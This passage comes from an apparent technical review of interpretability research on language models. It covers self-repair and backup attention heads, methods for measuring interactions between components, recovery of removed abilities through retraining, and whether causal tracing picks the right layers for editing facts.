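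The test covered 81 directions that come after the core and whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The large share of counterweights may reflect the choice of directions, so it isn't an estimate for the whole network.

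The count of 68 shows that these directions respond to the core, but not that they respond linearly. To test that, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each direction to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9 per cent of the direction's range, and explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. They had to allow a direction separate values for true and false statements, because a single value predicted the Mistral results worse than a simple average did.

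A curve fitted the new points considerably better than a line, but the curvature was slight and barely changed the slopes. The results count against a sharp switch in these directions, but they can't show that the response is a straight line rather than some other smooth shape. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

The weights partly predicted which directions would respond. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector written by the core lined up with the weights through which the direction reads the stream. In each model, a closer match tended to go with a steeper slope, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative. It also correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope, so it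 may not be specific to compensation.

The models showed the same responses before instruction training, which suggests that the responses arise during pretraining. Layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the directions Ahmad and colleagues checked for it, far less than Rushing and Nanda's work would suggest. The two results need not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with a different one, whereas a knockout usually shrinks the stream.

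### Dormant backups or standing counterweights?

Gong and colleagues, who search for components that matter more once others are removed, describe the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as dormant until the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers and measured the IOI circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, including five backup heads, followed the dose law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was a negative name mover, whose slope of −0.89 was about seven times the next largest.

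Three heads didn't fit. Two backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and the second negative name mover had a curved response. That response became linear when the researchers also controlled the first negative name mover, which had been passing on part of the signal. These results are fairly good evidence that much of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small is a graded response. But Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover working, so their test doesn't show how the two unresponsive backup heads behave when all three name movers are removed. They also acknowledge that a component with almost no connection to the core in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation.

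The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A head with an own value of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4 contributes 0 at the normal dose and 0.4 when the signal is gone. Tests at only those two doses could not distinguish it from a dormant backup, even though it follows the dose law and has no switch. Some directions in the Llama model show this pattern on a very small scale, with a positive own value and a negative slope that almost cancel. Which description is better matters little for Prediction 2, because knocking out that head in the intact model would show no effect either way.

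Knocking out a counterweight that works against the right answer raises the margin, so the component gets a negative score. A developer who ranks components by how much their removal hurts would put it at the bottom and might choose it for retraining, even though changing it could alter the behaviour considerably. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would avoid this mistake.

Rushing and Nanda offer another possible explanation for backups, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and the first to do so also writes a signal to the stream that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head copies the name instead. In support, they note that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been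 ablated, so "backup" describes their role on IOI sentences rather than a special kind of head. They also list evidence against the hypothesis, such as circuits whose steps can't easily move to another layer.

A more recent measurement suggests that known suppressors explain only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, and splits the resulting repair into the release of heads known to suppress copying, the response from all other components, and the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated, the response from other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. With twenty or more ablated, it was at least twice as large as the release. However, this response is a net total over many components, and some of them could be suppressors that nobody had yet identified.

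### What would the dose law mean for fine-tuning?

Ahmad and colleagues did not fine-tune anything in these experiments, so the following is an inference. If the response is close to linear, even small changes to a component should cause compensation in proportion to their size. For example, if fine-tuning weakened the core's signal by a tenth, moving the dose from 1 to 0.9, the Mistral neuron's contribution would rise by 0.04, compared with 0.40 if the signal disappeared.

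If compensation grows in proportion to the change, self-repair would lower the knockout score and the effect of fine-tuning by the same fraction, so it would not by itself make the score a poor predictor. A knockout that removes exactly the signal measures the loss after compensation, and a tenth of that loss would be a fair forecast for a tenth of the change. The mismatch would be serious only if backups switched on at some threshold, because a knockout would then include compensation that a small change never triggers.

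This fails for many ordinary knockouts because compensation levels off at large doses. For example, a counterweight might gain 0.4 for each unit of signal lost as the dose falls from 1 to −1, and nothing after that. Zero ablation at a dose of −5 is a change of six units, but the counterweight has gained only 0.8, or about 0.13 per unit. Scaling that result down to a small change would predict only a third of the actual compensation and overestimate the damage.

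Ahmad and colleagues never tested a dose above +1, so the law is untested for fine-tuning that strengthens a component, which must be common when a model learns something. Fine-tuning can also make a component write something unrelated to truth or falsehood, which the scale can't represent. Training may also alter the counterweights, including the weights that set their slopes. Apart from the IOI test, all the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, measured at a single token.

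Compression provides a little evidence that language models also compensate when a component is damaged but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads kept working, but less accurately, and the rest of the network still made up for part of the loss. Training also alters components while leaving them in place, though the changes it makes are not much like rounding errors.

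### What happens when training continues?

In all of these experiments, the weights stayed fixed. If a developer removes components and then resumes training, the remaining weights can change to recover the lost ability.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons in each model by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

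| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained almost all of it in two epochs (passes through the training data). Its knowledge of place names also moved. Before the removal, 22 per cent of the neurons in the last layer responded strongly to place names, the largest share of any layer. Afterwards, only 9 per cent did, and an earlier layer had the largest share, at 20 per cent.

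The neurons that took over tended to have responded to related things before. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After retraining it also responded to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and it later regained its response to "Bronze". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to learn the missing concept, but they caution that this is only a tendency.

The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did more harm than removing those that responded most to place names, so the ranking was a poor measure of which neurons mattered to that model. Its score after retraining was also higher than its original score, which suggests that some of the gain came from further learning of the task rather than recovery. The retraining data labelled place names, so the models could relearn them directly. The experiment therefore shows that a network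 can rebuild an ability elsewhere when it is retrained on data that require it, but not that the ability would return during training on something else.

Retraining doesn't always move a lost ability to different components. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers corrupted a model by fine-tuning it, then retrained it on clean data. On one task, completing a range of years with a later year, the ability had returned after three epochs of retraining, and the same attention heads and MLP layers did much the same jobs as before. The likely reason is that those components had been altered but not deleted, so training could restore them, which was probably easier than building a replacement.

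Recovery also requires spare capacity. Hassibi and Stork's tiny XOR network could not recover when the wrong weight was deleted, but large language models have far more spare capacity than that network did.

### How do networks and genomes compare?

Self-repair can be compared with the gene knockouts that show no effect, but a forward pass and a training run resemble genetic compensation in different ways.

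| | Gene knockout | Ablation in one forward pass | Ablation followed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What responds? | Other genes, which become more or less active | Later components, and the final normalisation | Any weights that training may change |
| How quickly? | Usually as the organism develops, sometimes over generations | Within the same pass | Over many training steps |
| Is anything rewritten? | Usually only gene activity, but helpful mutations can spread | No | Yes, the weights |
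| What can the knockout hide? | A job that other genes now do | Part of the component's normal contribution | How much the model relied on the component before retraining |

Compensation within a forward pass is fairly similar to what happens when mouse cells lose the protein RPL22, which normally limits production of a related protein. If the iterative inference hypothesis is right, an early name mover head suppresses later ones in a similar way. In both cases, the mechanism that compensates was in place before the loss. But a mouse cell can keep making more of the related protein, whereas a network's response lasts only as long as the ablation and is gone on the next run, when the head is restored.

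Retraining after an ablation is the closer match to most genetic compensation. A zebrafish embryo that suddenly loses most of a gene's product (a knockdown) is like a network just after an ablation. A mutant that has developed without the gene (a knockout) is more like a network that has been trained further, because both have had a chance to adjust. This helps to explain why a knockdown can do more harm than a knockout.

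Cells and gradient descent differ mainly in what guides the adjustment. Transcriptional adaptation can start because a cell detects faulty mRNA, whether or not the resulting changes help. Gradient descent changes weights only in directions that lower the loss on the training data. It should therefore be better than a cell at restoring whatever that loss measures, but nothing directs it to restore anything else.

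Compensation matters for locate-then-tune because the model also adjusts during fine-tuning. If retraining a component harms the target task, further training steps will tend to repair the harm using whichever weights the mask leaves trainable. If it instead harms French translation and the data contain no French, nothing in the training will push the model to recover. Frozen components may still offset the damage within each forward pass, but usually only in part, and a knockout done before training cannot measure how well they will do so once the weights have changed.

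## How can interactions between components be measured?

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, support a behaviour, and losing the behaviour completely counts as a damage of 1. Either head alone might be enough (OR), the model might need both (AND), or each might supply half of the behaviour (ADDER).

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Damage from removing B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
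| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The interaction is the damage from knocking out both components together minus the damage from knocking out each one alone. In the OR case it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Both heads have a knockout score of zero, so a developer relying on Prediction 2 might train both and put the whole behaviour at risk. In the AND case the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because either knockout alone destroys the behaviour and adding the scores counts the same loss twice.

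Synthetic lethality in yeast is an OR case. Its interaction came out as −1 because geneticists measure growth, whereas this table measures damage.

### Sharing credit or separating interactions

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each component a single number that takes the other components into account. Suppose a researcher removes all $n$ components one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component $c$ is the extra damage from removing it, averaged over every possible order:

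$$\varphi_c = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[d(S \cup \{c\}) - d(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all components, $S$ is the set removed before $c$, and $d(S)$ is the damage from removing everything in $S$. The fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $c$.

In the OR case, removing A causes damage of 0 if A is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. In the AND case, the damage is 1 if A is removed first and 0 if it is removed second, so the average is again ½. Redundant heads therefore get nonzero Shapley values, even though knocking out either one alone does no damage. But a developer can't tell from these values whether one head can replace the other or the model needs both.

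The Möbius formula keeps the interactions separate. For any set of components $T$, it defines

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, d(R).$$

For a pair of components, the interaction is the one in the table. For three, it is the damage from knocking out all three, minus the damage from knocking out each pair, plus the damage from knocking out each component alone. Adding the interactions of all the subsets of a set, including the single components, gives the exact damage from knocking out the whole set.

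The Shapley value is what remains after dividing each of these interactions equally among its members:

$$\varphi_c = \sum_{T \ni c} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the OR case, head A gets 0 for its own effect plus half of the +1 interaction, for a total of 1/2. In the AND case, it gets 1 for its own effect plus half of the −1 interaction, which is also 1/2. Dividing the interaction therefore hides its sign, which distinguishes the two cases.

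Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three heads can do a job, knocking out one or two of them is harmless, so all the pairwise interactions are zero and only the triple has an interaction, of +1. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets in all. Each set needs its own run, so researchers look for shortcuts.

### Patching in both directions

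Comparing noising with denoising can distinguish OR from AND without knocking out components in pairs. In the OR case, noising A changes nothing because B still works, but restoring A alone in a run on the altered prompt brings back the whole behaviour. In the AND case, noising A destroys the behaviour, and restoring A alone has no effect because B is still missing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this comparison into a search method. They test the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. They make two lists of equal length, one of the most important connections according to noising and one of the most important according to denoising. A connection only on the noising list belongs to an AND gate, one only on the denoising list belongs to an OR gate, and one on both lists belongs to an ADDER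 gate.

The noising and denoising lists must be of similar length. If the noising list were longer, it would include weaker ADDER connections that had missed the cut for denoising, and the method would mislabel them as AND. Testing each connection directly in both directions takes two patched runs instead of one. With the gradient shortcut, the second direction adds only one more backward pass.

Chen and colleagues checked the labels on GPT-2 Small and the IOI task by removing one or two connections of the same type into the same component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections changed the output much more than removing one. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same known role in the IOI circuit, while those into an AND gate usually came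 from heads with different roles.

Removing a circuit found by both noising and denoising harmed the task more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. Noising misses some redundant connections, which keep working after the circuit is removed. Which redundant connections it finds is also more or less random. With one search method, 5,000-connection circuits found from different random starts differed by about 510 more connections on average when the search used noising alone than when it used both.

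The method can't show how common redundancy is, because the mix of gates depends on how the researcher searches. One kind of search found roughly equal numbers of all three gates, while another found far more ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues also limit their analysis to gates that feed directly into the output. Suppose one path needs both A and B, another needs both C and D, and either path is enough. Noising A breaks only the first path, so the behaviour survives. Restoring A alone doesn't repair the first path, because B is still missing. The same is true of B, C and D, so all four components would score zero in both directions even though together they produce the whole behaviour.

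### Interactions grow with the size of the patch

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same two kinds of patch to calculate how strongly a component interacts with the rest of the model:

$$\text{INT} = \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect}.$$

This takes four runs for one component: the original prompt, the altered prompt, and one patched run in each direction. All components can share the first two, so testing GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes 290 runs for each pair of prompts. The sign of INT is the reverse of the sign in the damage table. For an OR pair, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so INT is −1. For an AND pair, INT is +1.

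An ordinary noising score includes this interaction, which can be large. In the IOI task, restoring the output of one name-mover head raised the answer margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Noising the same head lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth among heads by this measure. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on three things:

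$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the component. $\bar{H}$ is an average of the second derivatives of the result with respect to the stream, and corresponds to the Hessian in the earlier case of weights. If the later calculation is linear over the range of the patch, $\bar{H}$ is zero and there is no interaction.

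When the outputs of six heads were moved gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on another, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The measured interaction therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI prompts with the names swapped, the correlation was 0.919. When the altered prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

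Choosing similar prompts to avoid interactions can make noising miss relevant heads. Noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26 when the names are swapped, but it ranks one of them second when the names are unrelated. These heads help to detect that a name appears twice, and swapping the names still leaves one repeated. They contribute almost entirely through interactions with later heads.

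The formula also has implications for fine-tuning, though Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not train anything. If the changes to a component and to the rest of the model were both a tenth as large, their separate effects would shrink to roughly a tenth of their original size, but their interaction would shrink to roughly a hundredth. Light fine-tuning should therefore produce weaker interactions than a full knockout. But fine-tuning can change every component at once, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, so many small interactions could still add up.

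Interactions between large groups of heads can be strong enough to reverse a group's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which lowered the answer margin by 4.75. Noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The 118 heads therefore raise the margin when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is noised.

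Tests on artificial networks may miss this problem. Some researchers check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know exactly which components such a network uses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these networks and found essentially no interactions between a component and the rest of the model in 99 of them. Good results on such networks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in a trained language model.

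INT also adds up a component's interactions with everything else, so finding the backups for a particular set of heads requires removing that set. For three of the four backup heads in GPT-2 Small with negative INT values, noising the name movers changed the head's own effect by at most 0.02, even though a negative value might suggest that the head stands in for them. A different backup head had an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed.

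### Which parts matter more after others are gone?

Gong and colleagues call their method for doing this conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. They ablate each remaining component $u$ in the intact model, then ablate it again with $S$ already removed. The score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}).$$

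Here $z_S$ is the list of logits after removing $S$, and $z_{\varnothing}$ is the list from the intact model. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities the same.

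Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to detect from measurements of each component in the intact model. A simplified version of their example has the output

$$y = q + (1 - q)\, b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal. The backup has an activation of $b = 1$. Another component, $n$, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula at all.

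While the primary set works, $y$ is 1 regardless of $b$. Removing the backup or the irrelevant component $n$ changes nothing, and $y$ has zero sensitivity to both. Their activations are also equal, so any score calculated only from activation, sensitivity and knockout effect is the same for both. After the primary set is removed, $y = b$, so removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

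The proof applies only to perfectly dormant backups and to scores based on one component at a time. Comparing components can still help identify backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, and this identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

The real backups in GPT-2 Small are not completely dormant either. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases fit a graded response, like the one Ahmad and colleagues found, better than an on-off switch.

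To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups fell. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Score | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
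| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The top eight heads in the best of these rankings included only four of the known backups, though some of the other four heads may be backups that nobody has identified. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal, the answer margin fell by a further 0.90. When they held random heads instead, it fell by a further 0.27.

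Removing the eight backups alone lowered the margin by 0.30, and removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.28, but removing both groups lowered it by 1.30. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of +0.72.

Conditional co-ablation takes 283 ablated runs per prompt for these heads, plus the ordinary run. Measuring each head's interaction with each name mover separately would take 567 and would omit interactions among three or more heads. Conditional co-ablation includes these higher-order interactions because its score is based on a change in output that equals the sum of every Möbius interaction linking the candidate to members of the primary set. In this circuit the higher-order interactions added little, since the pairwise version scored 0.927. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the 1,024 heads on 48 prompts took six minutes on one graphics processor.

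The main drawback is that the researcher has to supply the primary set. Gong and colleagues took the 16 trios, out of 5,000 random ones, that best matched the name movers in depth and effect size. Using each as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The set need not be complete, since one name mover was enough to reach 0.94. But adding four irrelevant heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. A developer who wants to know whether a low-scoring head is safe to train would therefore have to know which heads it might be backing up.

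The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the score and how much each head contributed to repair averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by their score. On average, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the four with ten random heads. But choosing the ten by a gradient-based score from the intact model led to 6.9 times as much damage, so removing a primary set first gave no clear advantage. Induction heads may work in parallel, in which case there would be no dormant backups to find.

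### Some searches find no backup

The same idea can test whether an ability has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* studied how four models tell whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. The original circuits recovered at least 85 per cent of this behaviour. After their connections were removed, a second search was run, and the best new circuit in any of the models recovered less than 0.1 per cent.

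Removing only the 20 most important connections left between 1 and 6 per cent of the behaviour, and a second search found no circuit that recovered more than 6 per cent. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections always left at least 58 per cent. This looks much more like an AND structure than an OR structure, so a developer shouldn't assume that every ability has a spare copy.

This search could miss even a compact backup if it relied on the same input connection as the main circuit. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, and cutting it could disable both at once.

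### Estimating interactions from random ablations

Removing random sets of components avoids having to choose a primary set. An early example is Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020. Gong and colleagues describe it as averaging a neuron's effect across many sets of other neurons.

Averaging gives redundant parts some credit, but it can also hide an effect that changes sign. In the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one backup head harmed the task in the intact model, with an effect of −0.36 on the answer margin, but had an effect of +0.24 after they noised the name movers. The average is −0.06, so a head that matters in both states would look almost irrelevant.

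In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate the interactions themselves. They tested the method mainly on prompt words and image patches, but it works the same way for any parts a researcher can remove.

The researcher removes many random sets of parts and records the model's output each time. They then fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the list of remaining parts. They convert the trees into a sum of interaction terms and keep the largest terms. In two of the tasks, about 200 terms predicted the output as well as all of them.

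Each term is a Fourier coefficient. If $f(R)$ is the output when only the parts in $R$ remain, the coefficient for a set $T$ is

$$F(T) = 2^{-n} \sum_{R \subseteq N} f(R)\,(-1)^{|T \cap R|}.$$

The coefficient for the pair of heads A and B is −¼ in the OR case and +¼ in the AND case, so it distinguishes the two cases. The coefficient for each head alone is −¼ in both cases. A Möbius interaction compares small removals with the intact model, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over every combination of the other parts.

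The approach depends on most interactions being negligible and on strongly interacting groups containing smaller groups that also interact strongly. Butler and colleagues checked the second condition by taking each of the strongest interactions and leaving out one member at a time. On average, more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups were also among the strongest interactions. Decision trees suit this pattern because they build up groups one part at a time.

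Testing random sets of components can also detect an OR pair, in which either of two heads is enough. A typical random set leaves out half of the components, so one head is often present without the other, and each shows an effect of its own. Larger redundant groups are harder to detect. If any one of ten heads is enough, a given head matters only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in one random set out of 512.

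For $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ runs per input. They report that an earlier method, SPEX, needed about ten times as many runs to be equally accurate, and that their predictions were roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a linear method that ignores interactions. They also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of exam questions. Interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them prune more heads than the linear method did.

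It is less clear how well such estimates describe the intact model. A network with half of its heads removed may barely work, and the remaining heads could interact differently than they do near the starting point of fine-tuning. The table compares the computation each method would need for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on one prompt or pair of prompts, including the ordinary runs.

| Measurement | Model runs | Interactions it can measure |
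|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head alone | 145 | None |
| Patch each head in both directions | 290 | Each head with the rest of the model as a whole |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing three heads | 284 | Each other head with those three |
| Random ablations, at the budgets used for ProxySPEX | About 2,100 to 8,300 | The strongest ones among any heads |
| Ablate every pair | 10,441 | All pairs |
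| Ablate every combination | About $2 \times 10^{43}$ | All |

### Retraining the model to shrink the circuit

Researchers can test every combination of connections if the circuit is small enough. A circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, whereas one with 400 connections has 79,800 pairs and $2^{400}$ subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) therefore retrains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections.

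In each round, the program ranks the remaining connections by estimated effect and cuts the weakest 30 per cent. A cut connection carries the value it has on an altered prompt. With the base weights frozen, the program trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text (a measure of how poorly it predicts that text) rises by no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

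Senthil Kumar tried this procedure on four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one a leading search method found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without retraining, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset. In 11 of them no smaller subset could do the task, and the other eight contained connections that the search should have cut. Ablating pairs of connections revealed dependencies that single ablations had missed. Testing all the pairs in equally accurate circuits from the original models would have taken a median of 55 times as many ablations.

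But these tests describe the retrained model, and retraining probably removes some of the redundancy that a researcher wants to measure. If either of two connections is enough in the original model, the program can cut one and train the adapter to rely on the other. The final circuit then looks minimal, even though the original model had a backup connection.

The retrained circuits keep some of the original mechanism. For the IOI task, the retrained circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which had known roles in the published circuit. In the original model, a circuit needed 61 heads to match that accuracy, and 36 of them had no known role. In 10 of 11 comparisons between circuits with equal numbers of connections, the retrained circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits found without retraining. Senthil Kumar describes the IOI result as part of the published mechanism that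 is sufficient for the task, not a reconstruction of the whole. The parts left out could include the backup components, which Prediction 2 is most likely to get wrong.

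## Do knockout scores find the right place to edit or erase a fact?

Facts make a convenient test of Prediction 1 because a developer can specify exactly what should change and check whether it did. Researchers have tried to replace facts in language models (model editing) and to erase them (a form of unlearning). In both cases, many first looked for where the model stores the fact and then changed the weights there.

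### Causal tracing and ROME

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced both a way to locate facts, causal tracing, and a way to edit them, ROME, in 2022. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completed with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowered that probability to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noised prompt again, restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers at one token, and measures how much of the probability returns:

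$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised, layers restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised}).$$

A large effect means those outputs carry enough information to restore the answer. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers, so they edited those layers.

ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer, the matrix that holds the vectors its neurons add to the residual stream. It replaces this matrix $W$ with

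$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}.$$

The vector $b$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and $a$ determines what the layer adds for those inputs. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a $b$ that responds to the fact's subject but as little as possible to other subjects. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

ROME changes facts reliably, but its success at layer 6 is evidence for causal tracing only if edits at other layers do worse.

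### Do edits work better where tracing effects are larger?

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each one at nine layers, separately. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place to edit, a fact should be easier to replace at a layer where its tracing effect is large.

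The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their largest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still worked.

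These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict. Other editing methods left more failures to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They tested each of the four methods on four variants of the task, each designed to bring editing closer to what tracing measures.

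| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gave to the noised prompt |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make the true answer more likely |

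In these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in fact forcing, which uses the same noised prompt as tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing a fairly early MLP layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. It did not change when the researchers located facts by zeroing representations instead of tracing, or when they scored edits by whether the edits carried over to paraphrases or left facts about similar subjects alone.

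Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing one. This is the most surprising result, because a knockout ought to be a better guide to weakening a mechanism than to adding something new. A possible reason is that an edit can make "Seattle" less likely either by weakening whatever produces "Seattle" or by adding something that outweighs it.

Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results as a whole. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be odd, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. In their view, tracing shows which representations carry a fact, but editing requires knowing where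 a change would work best. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Choosing the place by trial

If a fact can be edited in almost any layer, a developer can look for the place where editing does least harm. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this by trying different places with ordinary fine-tuning. They blame fine-tuning's long-standing reputation as a weak editing method on how earlier studies used it. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set several times, as in normal training, raised one method's success rate on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent. Averaging the gradients from several facts at each step also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

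They then compared 160 places to train in Llama. In each of its 32 layers, they separately trained the entire layer, its attention weights, its whole MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. They did the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

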